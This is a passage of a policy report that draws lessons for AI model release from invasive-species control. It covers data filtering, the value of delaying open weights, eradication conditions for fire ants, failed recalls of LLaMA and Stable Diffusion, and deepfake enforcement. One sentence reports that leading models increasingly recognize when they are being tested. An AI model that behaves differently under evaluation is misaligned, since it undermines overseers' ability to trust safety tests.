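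Other work suggests that results depend on how the filtering is done. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025 that filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered their models' scores on harmful knowledge about a third of the way to random guessing, with little effect on other abilities. That effect is much weaker, though they did not run the same test. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model did about as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. The effect grew with model size, which makes the small scale of the earlier experiments less of a worry, though Rathi and Radford's largest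 model was still far smaller than GLM-5.3.

A different approach confines a chosen capability to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can withhold that part at release. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale, and that nobody yet knows in general which training texts produce which capabilities.

That gap matters most for hacking. A developer can remove much of the specialist biology from a general-purpose model and lose few customers, but many customers want programming skill, which overlaps heavily with the skill of attacking programs. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training, and filtering the original data would not have affected that. Z.AI could have left out the exercises in finding flaws, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders who wanted help finding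 them.

### The value of waiting

If filtering cannot remove a danger, the developer still has to decide when to release. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied a similar choice about whether to build on wilderness now or later, given that the wilderness cannot be restored. They showed that when an action is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

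Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 8 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it at any time causes harm of 100. At the end of the first period, the developer learns whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 16 | −84 | 6 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
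| Wait, then release if harmless | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

A developer that compares only releasing now with never releasing would release now, since 6 is more than 0. Waiting is better than either, because it loses only half the benefit if the model is harmless and avoids all the harm if the model is dangerous.

Hosted access and vetted testers can reduce the loss from waiting, because they provide some of the benefits and information before the developer does anything irreversible. This is the best argument for releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. Two weeks is also a tiny part of the time people will use the model, so the loss from the delay was much smaller than the 8 in the example.

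### The case against waiting

Waiting delays a model's benefits, and if those benefits are large enough, releasing now is better. If the benefit in each period were 10 instead of 8, releasing now would be worth 10 and waiting only 9. With the other numbers unchanged, releasing now becomes the better choice once the benefit exceeds about 9.1. Those who lose most from a delay may also be easy to overlook, such as a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside host.

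A delay is also worth little if nobody learns from it. In the example, a developer that still faced a 10% chance of danger after the first period would not release at all, because the expected harm of 10 exceeds the remaining benefit of 8. Waiting would then be worth 0, compared with 6 for releasing at once.

Real tests fall somewhere in between. If a test never flags a harmless model as dangerous but misses some dangerous ones, waiting is better than immediate release only if the test catches at least 87% of the dangerous ones. That is a demanding standard, since Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Two weeks of tests also cannot show what criminals will think of over two years, and some flaws may be found only after thousands of outside researchers have the weights. A short delay, however, can be worthwhile even if it reveals much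 less.

Rivals further weaken the developer's case for waiting. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company considers too dangerous to open. If a rival releases an equivalent model in the first period regardless of what the developer does, any harm happens anyway, and a developer that waits only loses its own first-period benefit. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile for the developer once the chance of such a release exceeds about 13%. However, if the rival's model provides the same benefits as well as the same harms, the public loses nothing when the first developer waits, and it gains if the rival holds back too.

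Commercial pressure makes it tempting for a developer to assume that rivals will not show the same restraint. When Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, made GLM-5.2 open source in June, its shares rose 32.8% in a day, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. Some of the rise was probably due to a US order at the same time that suspended overseas access to leading American models. The shares fell by nearly 4% on the day Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and the delay to its weights, though an analyst quoted by eWeek was worried about the company's finances, not the delay.

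### Many small risks

Developers release new models every few months, so the risk accumulates. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty releases does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the total under 5%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 0.26%. The chances may not be independent, and the total would be lower than 18% if all the models are safe or dangerous for the same underlying reason, but a developer would need to know this before relying on it.

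Assessing only marginal risk can hide how much total risk has built up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. GLM-5.3 scored 22 percentage points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3 and 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, which had come out about ten weeks earlier. A developer that always compares its model with the latest rival will tend to find a small difference, even if the whole field has advanced a lot over the year.

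Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether such trends should change their thresholds. A developer can do this for its own models, but the risk to the public comes from everyone's releases together. Twenty companies that each release one model with a 1% risk create the same 18% chance of disaster as one company that releases twenty such models, even though each of the twenty companies can truthfully report that its own release was 99% safe.

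## Fire ants in Australia: when eradication is feasible and when to stop trying

When prevention fails, only eradication can end the problem, so people are reluctant to give up on it. Australia has been trying since 2001 to eradicate the red imported fire ant, a South American species that stings in swarms and can cause fatal allergic reactions. *Red Imported Fire Ants and Australian households* (Watson and Campbell, 2026) estimates that the ant would cost households A$1.08 billion a year if it spread across the country. About A$195 million of that is the statistical value of 33 deaths, not money households would spend, but the estimate also leaves out damage to farming and nature.

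### Twenty-five years in Queensland

Fire ants were found in Brisbane in 2001, at the port and in the suburb of Richlands. According to Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin's *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review* (2021), they had probably been in south-east Queensland since about 1992 and already occupied between 28,000 and 71,000 hectares. By 2003 the first campaign had reduced the infestation so much that governments expected it to succeed. They cut its funding severely, and the ants rebounded within a few years.

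Crews inject insecticide into the nests they find. Over larger areas they scatter bait, often from helicopters. The bait is corn grit soaked in oil and a chemical that stops the queen producing new workers. Worker ants carry it back to the nest, and the colony dies out as its existing workers age. This treatment has not stopped the ants, but it has slowed their spread to about 5 kilometres a year, compared with 48 in the United States and 80 in China.

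| Review | Area under control measures | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 93,000 hectares | Methods inadequate, so focus on containment for 18–24 months |
| 2016 | 341,000 hectares (mapped in 2015) | A small window for eradication remains, but A$19 million a year is too little |
| 2019 | 645,000 hectares | Too early to say whether eradication will work |
| 2021 | 748,000 hectares | Impossible under the existing plan and budget, possible with a much larger programme |

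Only a small fraction of this land has fire ants. Governments had spent A$367 million by 2017, when they agreed to a ten-year plan worth A$411 million. In 2023 they approved A$593 million for the four years to 2027. AAP's *Australia warned to wage all out war on fire ant menace* puts the total committed at A$1.28 billion.

Eradication has gone much better with smaller outbreaks. The National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *Eradication Plan 2023* (2023) lists six incursions that authorities declared eradicated between 2010 and 2019. The original one, at the Port of Brisbane, took eleven years, and the other five took two to four. Crews at several of these sites used the same baits and injections as in the main campaign, so the methods can work.

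The main campaign now aims to finish by 2032. The state government commissioned the consultancy GHD to review it, and the resulting *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026) rates the campaign "amber", meaning success appears feasible but significant problems need attention. In 2024–25 the programme spent its full treatment budget of about A$90 million but treated only 71% of the planned area. The Queensland Government (2026) reports that extra aerial baiting reduced ant numbers by an average of 86% in some of the worst areas. This is good suppression, but the surviving ants can still breed.

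In November 2026 officials destroyed a nest in western Sydney and then found a wider infestation there, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026). The infestation included a colony with several queens, a fast-spreading form that nobody had previously detected in New South Wales.

The people GHD consulted clearly preferred eradication to permanent management. Much of the dispute is about money. The Invasive Species Council, a campaign group, thinks meeting the 2032 target will take A$200–300 million a year, according to Professional Pest Manager's *Independent Review into Fire Ant Eradication Program*. The projected budget for 2026–27 is A$174.5 million. The Council of Mayors (SEQ)'s *Queensland takes the fight to stamp out fire ants to Canberra* (2025) argues that too little federal money is spent on the growing ant populations in and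 around the cities.

There has been less scrutiny of whether eradication is still possible. The instructions given to GHD excluded technical feasibility, a cost-benefit analysis and any alternative to eradication. In 2023, the state's auditor had recommended periodic, independent checks on feasibility (National Fire Ant Eradication Program, 2025).

### Six conditions

In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien set out six conditions for choosing eradication over continuing control. Eradication cannot work without the first three, and the other three determine whether it is the better choice. Bomford and O'Brien had animals such as goats and rabbits in mind, but their reasoning also applies to insects and even to copies of an AI model.

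To eradicate a species, people have to remove animals faster than they breed at every density, including when few are left and each one is hard to find. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, hunters needed 1,000 working days to find and kill the last goat. For fire ants, the programme assumes that each round of bait is 80% effective and calculates that six rounds give 99.994% confidence of success, or 1 − 0.2⁶. But if 80% is the share of colonies killed, 99.994% is the chance that any one colony dies. With 10,000 colonies, the chance of killing them all would be about 53%.

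In practice, treatment also leaves gaps. In 2020–21, crews missed 4.5% of one eradication area and 2.8% of another because of rain, crops, free-range poultry, locked gates and owners who refused. More rounds do not help on land that crews miss every time. At one 70-hectare property, surveyors found no fire ants in 2005 and an estimated 32,000 mounds in 2010. The campaign meets this condition on land it treats thoroughly but has not met it across the region.

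Eradication also requires that no new animals arrive. The programme recorded seven new incursions between 2006 and 2021, and the ants in western Sydney probably came in with imported goods. Bomford and O'Brien point out that 15 of California's "successful" insect eradications were of the same fruit fly species. Cleared land in Queensland can also be reinfested from Brisbane. In late 2020, 44% of the nurseries and 41% of the hay businesses that inspectors checked were breaking the rules on moving materials that can carry ants. The campaign fails this condition, although quick action against small outbreaks limits the consequences.

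Eradication also requires that every animal capable of breeding be at risk from the treatment. In colonies with several queens, the dominant queens eat first and the others may get too little bait. Even so, early trials using bait alone eradicated these infestations in 24–30 months, compared with 15–18 months for single-queen infestations. No type of colony seems immune, but the campaign meets this condition only in part because colonies on land that crews cannot enter or treat are not at risk.

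Managers must also be able to detect the species when it is rare. People walking in a line find about 80% of nests, and trained dogs do at least as well, but fire ants cannot yet be detected reliably across the whole 800,000-hectare region. Remote-sensing cameras can search much larger areas than people or dogs, and the Department of Agriculture's *Cost-effectiveness of biosecurity response options to red imported fire ants* cites tests in which the cameras detected 75% of nests. However, the programme retired its only unit in 2015 and had no replacement in full use until 2021.

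Eradication must also be better value than continuing control after discounting. The Australia Institute's *Red imported fire ants* says government-commissioned modelling made the case look marginal because it covered only 15 years. Over a longer period, the institute estimates a benefit of A$3 to A$9 per dollar spent, compared with A$25 in the 2016 review. Scott-Orr and colleagues put the annual cost of eradication by 2032 at A$300–550 million, including state and local spending, and the annual cost of containment at A$300–600 million or more, with no end date. If those figures are right, attempting eradication costs about as much each year as containment, and the campaign probably meets this condition. A cheaper way to contain the ants would make eradication harder to justify.

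Finally, eradication needs public and political support. All nine Australian governments contribute money, and most people at GHD's workshops supported the programme. But only 76 attended, and many of them worried about public mistrust and misinformation over the chemicals. Some tenants have threatened crews with violence. Support is adequate for now, but even a few refusals leave gaps in treatment.

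On a strict reading of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions, the campaign should not be expected to succeed, because they consider eradication unachievable if any of the first three is unmet. They also require a fixed end date, without which they consider a campaign to be continuing control rather than eradication. The Queensland campaign has always had a target date, but governments have repeatedly moved it.

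### How often eradication works

Evidence from other campaigns also suggests that an infestation's size is the main obstacle. In *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California targeted between 1972 and 2000. Professionals usually eradicated infestations smaller than a hectare. They eradicated about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn took 1,000 hectares as the realistic limit.

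Two infestations of the same size can require very different amounts of work. Dane Panetta and Susan Timmins argued in 2004 that assessments should consider not just area but also how many separate infestations there are, how easily people can reach and see the plants, and how long the seeds survive.

In 2012 Therese Pluess and colleagues followed their review of 136 eradication campaigns with a data-mining study of 173 campaigns against 94 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Half of the campaigns succeeded. Success was more likely in greenhouses and other man-made habitats, and when work began within four years of someone noticing the problem. Their first review had found a significant effect only for the size of the infested area, so the evidence that speed matters in its own right is mixed.

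In *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (2014), Patrick Tobin and colleagues compiled data on 672 programmes against 130 species of insects and their relatives in 91 countries. The size of the infested area and how easily people could detect the species both affected the outcome. The amount spent, which depended largely on the size of the infestation, did not. A bigger budget alone may therefore not be enough for the Queensland campaign to succeed.

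In 2020, Olaf Booy and colleagues published expert assessments of 95 species that threaten the European Union's wildlife, 60 not yet established there and 35 established in limited areas. The experts generally thought it more feasible to eradicate new arrivals than established species. Their judgements are useful for setting priorities, but they do not measure how often eradication campaigns would succeed.

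The area under fire ant controls is 800 times Rejmánek and Pitcairn's limit for eradicating weeds. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because ants leave no seeds in the soil and carry the bait to their own queens, and most of the controlled area has no ants. Historical success rates, however, may overstate the chance of success, because agencies tend to attempt eradication where they expect it to work. Still, the fire ant record fits the general pattern, since eradication has succeeded against several small outbreaks but not, so far, against the large one.

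### When to switch to containment

Suppose a government has failed to eradicate a species and has to choose between paying for another round and switching to containment. Another round is worth funding if

*pV* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the round finishes the job, *V* is the present value of the permanent costs it would avoid, and *C* is its price.

If containment costs $30 million a year for ever and the discount rate is 5%, *V* is 30/0.05, or $600 million. A round costing $100 million is then worth funding if its chance of success is more than one in six. At a discount rate of 10%, *V* falls to $300 million and the break-even chance rises to one in three. Delay also raises the break-even chance, to about 27% at a 5% discount rate if the savings start only after ten years.

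If a failed round still suppresses the species enough to prevent $40 million of damage, its net cost is $60 million and the break-even chance of success falls to one in ten. The break-even calculation should therefore use the extra cost of attempting eradication compared with containment over the same years.

The lowest estimate for containing fire ants is A$300 million a year. If trying to eradicate them cost A$100 million a year more than that for ten years, the extra spending would have a present value of A$772 million at a 5% discount rate. Success would avoid containment costs from the eleventh year onwards, with a present value of A$3.7 billion, so the attempt would be worthwhile if it had at least a 21% chance of success. A reasonable person could put the chance above or below that.

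The rule leaves out what governments have already spent on fire ants. That money is a sunk cost, gone whether they continue or stop, so it is not a reason to do either. Its results can still affect the decision, because experienced crews may raise the chance of success and lower ant densities may reduce the cost of the next round. Past failures also matter, as evidence about *p*.

Advisers have repeatedly judged that the fire ants could be eradicated, and reviews in 2002, 2004, 2006, 2016 and 2021 all supported continuing or expanding the attempt. The 2016 review relied partly on a model that gave a 99.9% probability that all the ants were inside the boundary mapped in 2015. In the winter of 2017, a small ground search found ants 10–11 kilometres beyond the nearest known nests. Scott-Orr and colleagues attribute this to the ants spreading while governments were arranging the new plan. If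 so, the estimate may have been right in 2015 but was out of date by the time anyone acted on it.

If each of four rounds really had a 50% chance of success, all four would fail only about 6% of the time, so after four failures the 50% estimate was probably too high. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for someone with no other information, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then divides the first by the second. After four failures, it gives the next round a one in six chance of success, which is the break-even point in the first example.

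Agreeing in advance on when to switch from eradication to containment has had little effect in Queensland, although it should help. The 2002 reviewers suggested moving to containment if the ants were still there in 2004. The 2017 plan required action if meeting its targets within the agreed time or budget became unlikely. Officials invoked that clause after several finds outside the boundary in 2020–21, which led to the review that recommended a larger eradication programme. The current plan has a group responsible for preparing a switch to containment, but GHD found that the thresholds for action needed to be clearer.

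### When to declare success

Even when a campaign seems to be working, finding no ants does not prove that there are none. Managers often use a rule of thumb to declare eradication, such as two years without a detection for animals or three to five for weeds. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the probability of eradication instead.

Let *q* be the chance that the species is already gone before the surveys begin, and *s* the chance that one survey detects it if it is still there. After *n* surveys that find nothing, the chance that it is still present is

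(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ].

If a species is as likely to be present as absent, and each survey has a 60% chance of detecting it if it is there, the chance that it is present falls to 6% after three clean surveys, meaning surveys that find nothing, and to 1% after five. The starting odds matter a lot. If there was only a 20% chance that treatment had worked, the chance of survivors after three clean surveys would still be 20%. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of two islands where managers have poisoned the rats, one with complete bait coverage and one with large gaps. The same clean surveys should leave managers less confident that the rats are gone from the island with gaps.

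The formula assumes that each survey has an independent chance of finding any surviving colonies. If the last colonies are on a property that searchers cannot enter, every survey will miss them, and ten clean surveys will provide no more evidence about that property than one.

The fire ant programme aims to be more than 95% sure that the ants are gone before it declares success. Its modelling suggests surveying at least 17% of each 2,500-hectare zone every year and finding nothing for six years. If searchers found 80% of the nests on the land they covered, six years of surveys would have only a 58% chance of finding a single nest that never spread. The programme expects to do better because it assumes in its model that surviving ants multiply and become easier to find. The 95% target also applies to the region as a whole, so with 320 independent zones, each would have to be 99.98% likely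 to be clear.

A fixed target like 95% does not take account of what mistakes cost. Stopping too soon lets survivors spread, while searching too long wastes money that could protect somewhere else. Ramsey and colleagues describe a rule that minimizes the combined expected cost of the two errors. Suppose each survey costs $1 million, and finding survivors now instead of after a false declaration saves $50 million. With even starting odds and a 60% chance of detection, the figures are:

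| Clean surveys so far | Chance still present | Expected saving from one more survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8% | $4.1m |
| 3 | 6.0% | $1.8m |
| 4 | 2.5% | $0.75m |
| 5 | 1.0% | $0.3m |

Managers should stop after four clean surveys, because a fifth would cost more than it is expected to save. If wrongly declaring the ants eradicated were ten times as costly, they should stop after seven, so a much more dangerous species justifies more searching, but not ten times as much.

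Managers can also make a false declaration of eradication less harmful. The fire ant programme plans to keep staff and bait on standby after the last zone is clear, and to continue a small amount of surveillance. If someone then reports a nest, crews can treat it before it becomes another regional infestation. Governments can safely stop the full surveys sooner if they pay for that reserve for longer.

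## Llama and Stable Diffusion: attempts to recall released models

Meta tried to limit the spread of its leaked LLaMA model in 2023 by having copies taken down, and Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024. Australian crews can look for fire ants on any property they are allowed to enter, but a developer that wants to eradicate a released AI model cannot search the private computers that hold it.

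### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. According to CyberScoop, it offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread over BitTorrent, where users send pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

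In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download Llama's weights. Meta said that most of other users' copies of the repository also infringed its copyright, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. GitHub could do so because it hosted the pages, but neither company had that control over people exchanging the weights on BitTorrent.

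On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning that open models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors" (US Senate letter, 2023). They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers hosted access instead. Only one of their nine questions was about what Meta had done since the release to limit the damage.

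By then people had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned it to follow instructions and put the chatbot, Alpaca, online, but they soon took it down because it gave false and troubling answers. They could do so because they had not released Alpaca's weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they were withholding the weights while they talked to Meta. It also notes the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's copyright while people with bad intentions used the leaked model anyway.

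Meta soon stopped restricting access. VentureBeat reported in June that the company was moving towards a commercial release, and in July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, with open weights. After that, Meta had little reason to pursue copies of the older model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes images from written descriptions. The company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Its training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) that the dataset contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. He found them partly by comparing digital fingerprints of the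 dataset's images with those of known abuse material.

LAION, the organization behind the dataset, later released a cleaned-up version, but cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. Thiel therefore wanted the models withdrawn as well. He told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly versions that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images.

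Runway removed the model's page from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel's criticism may have played a part.

The removal did not stop people from using the model. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others that the page was gone and that they should use another one. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 41 days of posts from early 2026 on a 4chan board where people request and share sexual deepfakes. The Stable Diffusion family produced 42.4% of the fully synthetic images. That figure includes images from a newer model, SDXL, so the number that came from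 version 1.5 can't be determined from it.

The same researchers followed links from the board to 1,451 fine-tuned models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. Almost all the links led to a single archive for models that other sites had removed. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. The researchers collected only working links, so they could not tell how many deleted models were no longer available anywhere. They did find that a model can remain easy to get after the main repositories delete it.

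### Why recall fails

Neither attempt came close to meeting Bomford and O'Brien's six conditions for eradication, of which the first three are essential.

| Condition | LLaMA | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces copying | No | No |
| No new arrivals | Yes for the file, no for the capability | Yes for the file, no for the capability |
| Every copy is at risk | Only before the leak | Never |
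| Copies are detectable when rare | Only before the leak | Never |
| Better value than continuing control | Doubtful, since Meta soon released a successor | Probably, if it had been possible |
| Public and political support | Mixed | Strong for stopping abuse images, less clear for removing the model |

The first condition to fail is that every copy be at risk. For about a week, Meta could in principle have contacted everyone who had LLaMA, because it had approved them. After the link was posted on 4chan, unknown people had the weights on computers that Meta could not identify or access. Stable Diffusion 1.5 never met this condition because anyone could download it.

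Removal also has to outpace copying. If everyone who has a file passes it to one other person each day, a developer must delete half of all copies every day just to keep the number steady. Takedown notices can remove a file from public pages, but people can repost it faster than a company's lawyers can find it.

Killing 99% of an invasive animal population gains some time, because the survivors need to find food and breed. Copying a model file involves no such delay. If each holder shares one new copy per day, a single surviving copy becomes more than a thousand in ten days, and each one works as well as the original.

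The condition on new arrivals is unusual for a model because copies can be anywhere in the world, so there is no outside area from which the same file could arrive. But another developer can publish a model that does the same thing. Flux, an image generator from a different developer, accounted for 15.3% of the fully synthetic images on the 4chan board, so people would still have had a capable replacement if every copy of Stable Diffusion had been deleted.

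Even if a recall succeeded, nobody could confirm it, because a search of public websites cannot find copies on disconnected hard drives.

Thiel's more modest proposal was to suppress the models by keeping them off the main platforms. The archive weakens the effect by giving people one convenient place to find deleted models. Cui and colleagues conclude that repositories should concentrate on stopping harmful models before they are published.

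### When recall might work

A recall is most likely to succeed when few people have the weights and the developer knows who they are. Suppose each holder independently has a 95% chance of deleting every copy when asked. With 10 holders, there is about a 60% chance that they all do. With 100 holders, the chance falls to 0.6%. To raise it to 90%, each of the 100 holders would need about a 99.9% chance of deleting every copy.

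These figures are optimistic because a developer usually cannot check whether someone who promises to delete a file has done so. They also depend on the developer learning of a leak before anyone outside the group gets the file. Meta would probably have needed to act within hours, whereas California could take 17 days to start treating its seaweed.

Very large models are harder for ordinary people to use because they need more powerful hardware. According to Cui and colleagues, the image generator SDXL needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model, needs 24, more than many users have. The largest language models need far more, so most people who obtained one would have to rent computing power, and the companies that rent it out could refuse to run the model.

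A model's large size delays its use more than it delays the spread of its file. People can store weights they can't yet run, and others may find ways to run them on cheaper machines. Users of the 4chan board shared a guide to cutting the time Wan 2.1 takes to make a video on home hardware from 50 minutes to 5.

Even a perfect recall would only delay access to a model's capabilities, because the cost of training an equivalent falls over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

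### Acting on use instead

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who has them from adaptation, which reduces the resulting harm without changing either. A recall is the first kind. Governments have responded to sexual deepfakes mostly through adaptation, by acting against the people who make or share the images and the businesses that help them.

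They can do this because many abusers don't run a model themselves but use "nudification" websites and apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. Unlike a private copy of a model, these services have to be easy for customers to find, and most need a way to take payment.

Some of the new laws deal with images after someone has published them. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that since 19 May 2026 the law has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Britain has a 48-hour rule too. But a victim must first discover the image, and by then other people may have saved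 it.

Authorities have also seized websites' domain names. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney took down 12 deepfake sites that together hosted videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Search engines can still show results from such sites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. For ten of the members, Google still returned results from a site that authorities had seized nearly four months earlier.

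Hosts and payment firms can do more damage to a service by refusing to work with it. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a critical service provider cut it off. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) finds that nudification sites depend on a small number of hosting arrangements, so putting pressure on hosts is promising. But the operators use connected companies in different jurisdictions to evade enforcement. Some also take payment in Telegram Stars, a currency within the messaging app, which avoids the checks that banks and card companies make.

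Other businesses still profit from these services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a count of 705 million app-store downloads of nudification apps, which brought in $117 million. Part of that revenue goes to Apple and Google. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, Meta sued the operator of one group of apps, who had kept placing ads after Meta removed earlier ones. San Francisco's city attorney told Indicator that 11 of the sites his office sued had shut down, "at least in California".

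### The EU ban

The European Union has gone further by banning the tools. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, provide or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Its wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), does not require anyone to delete a model's weights.

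Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the ban's first day how they were keeping nudification apps off their services. The Commission was still consulting on guidelines for applying the ban, with comments due by 8 January 2027.

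That morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. When testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, none of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

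One day is too short to judge the ban. The test was also limited because the law protects identifiable people, and the person in the test picture did not exist. Most of the sites appeared to rely on users ticking a box or confirming that they had consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either examine how the services process photographs or get legal protection for tests with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

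At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the sites run their own copies of the model, Alibaba cannot switch those copies off. European authorities can still fine the sites' operators or press other companies to stop serving the sites.

### What has been measured

The best evidence on earlier measures is discouraging. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and the website MrDeepfakes closed a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other websites after these events. It compared their deepfake sections with their other pornographic sections, weighting the latter to match the deepfake sections' activity before April.

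Over the next 23 weeks, one site's deepfake section had on average 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted. Another site's section for AI-generated images had 103 more, and 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more. Two other sections showed no statistically significant change.

Some of this activity probably moved from MrDeepfakes, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. That average may understate its activity shortly before it closed, but the increase at the first site alone was more than five times that average.

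Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute increases to the combination of the law's passage and the closure of one large site, but other causes are plausible. Activity at the first site began to rise in March, before the House vote. Better image and video generators would also have raised activity in the deepfake sections without affecting the comparison sections. The study gives good reason to doubt that the two events reduced deepfakes overall, but weaker evidence that they caused the growth.

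The study ended in September 2025, before the 48-hour removal rule applied. No comparable estimate yet exists of how that rule, the 2026 domain seizures or the EU ban has affected the number of victims or images. Counts of seized domains and closed sites measure only enforcement, and the operators may have moved elsewhere.

As a rough indication, Indicator counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025, while the ten most-visited sites in October 2026 had more than 38 million. The two lists may contain different sites, so the true growth could be smaller. Nobody knows how much traffic there would have been without the new laws.

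Measures against businesses also miss people who make deepfakes for free. On the 4chan board, volunteers with the right hardware and skills fulfil strangers' requests, mostly using open-weight models. In 41 days the board hosted 24,105 sexual deepfakes, 56% of which depicted people who were not celebrities. There is no payment to block or app to remove, but a small group makes much of the material, and its most prolific member produced 780 items. Prosecuting a few such people might noticeably reduce the supply, if the police could identify them.

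## The spongy moth in the United States: containment that slows spread

Slowing the spread of a hazard may be worth paying for even when nobody can eliminate it. The United States has done this since 2000 with the spongy moth, whose caterpillars eat the leaves of more than 300 kinds of trees and shrubs, especially oaks. Several years of heavy leaf loss in a row can kill a tree. Federal and state agencies spend about $11 million a year to slow the moth's spread into new forests.

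### Slow the Spread

Étienne Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist, accidentally released the spongy moth in Medford, Massachusetts, in 1868 or 1869. Early attempts to eradicate it failed. Governments maintained a barrier along the Hudson River valley from 1923 to 1941. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002) count this barrier as a failure too, but Coleman and Liebhold (2023) report in *Slow the Spread*, a 20-year review for the US Forest Service, that it did slow the moth, although the moth had overrun the zone by 1939. The moth also overran a second barrier in the 1950s, which relied on the insecticide DDT.

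The national Slow the Spread programme began in 2000, after an eight-year pilot. It aimed to cut the moth's historical rate of spread, 19.6 kilometres a year, by 60%.

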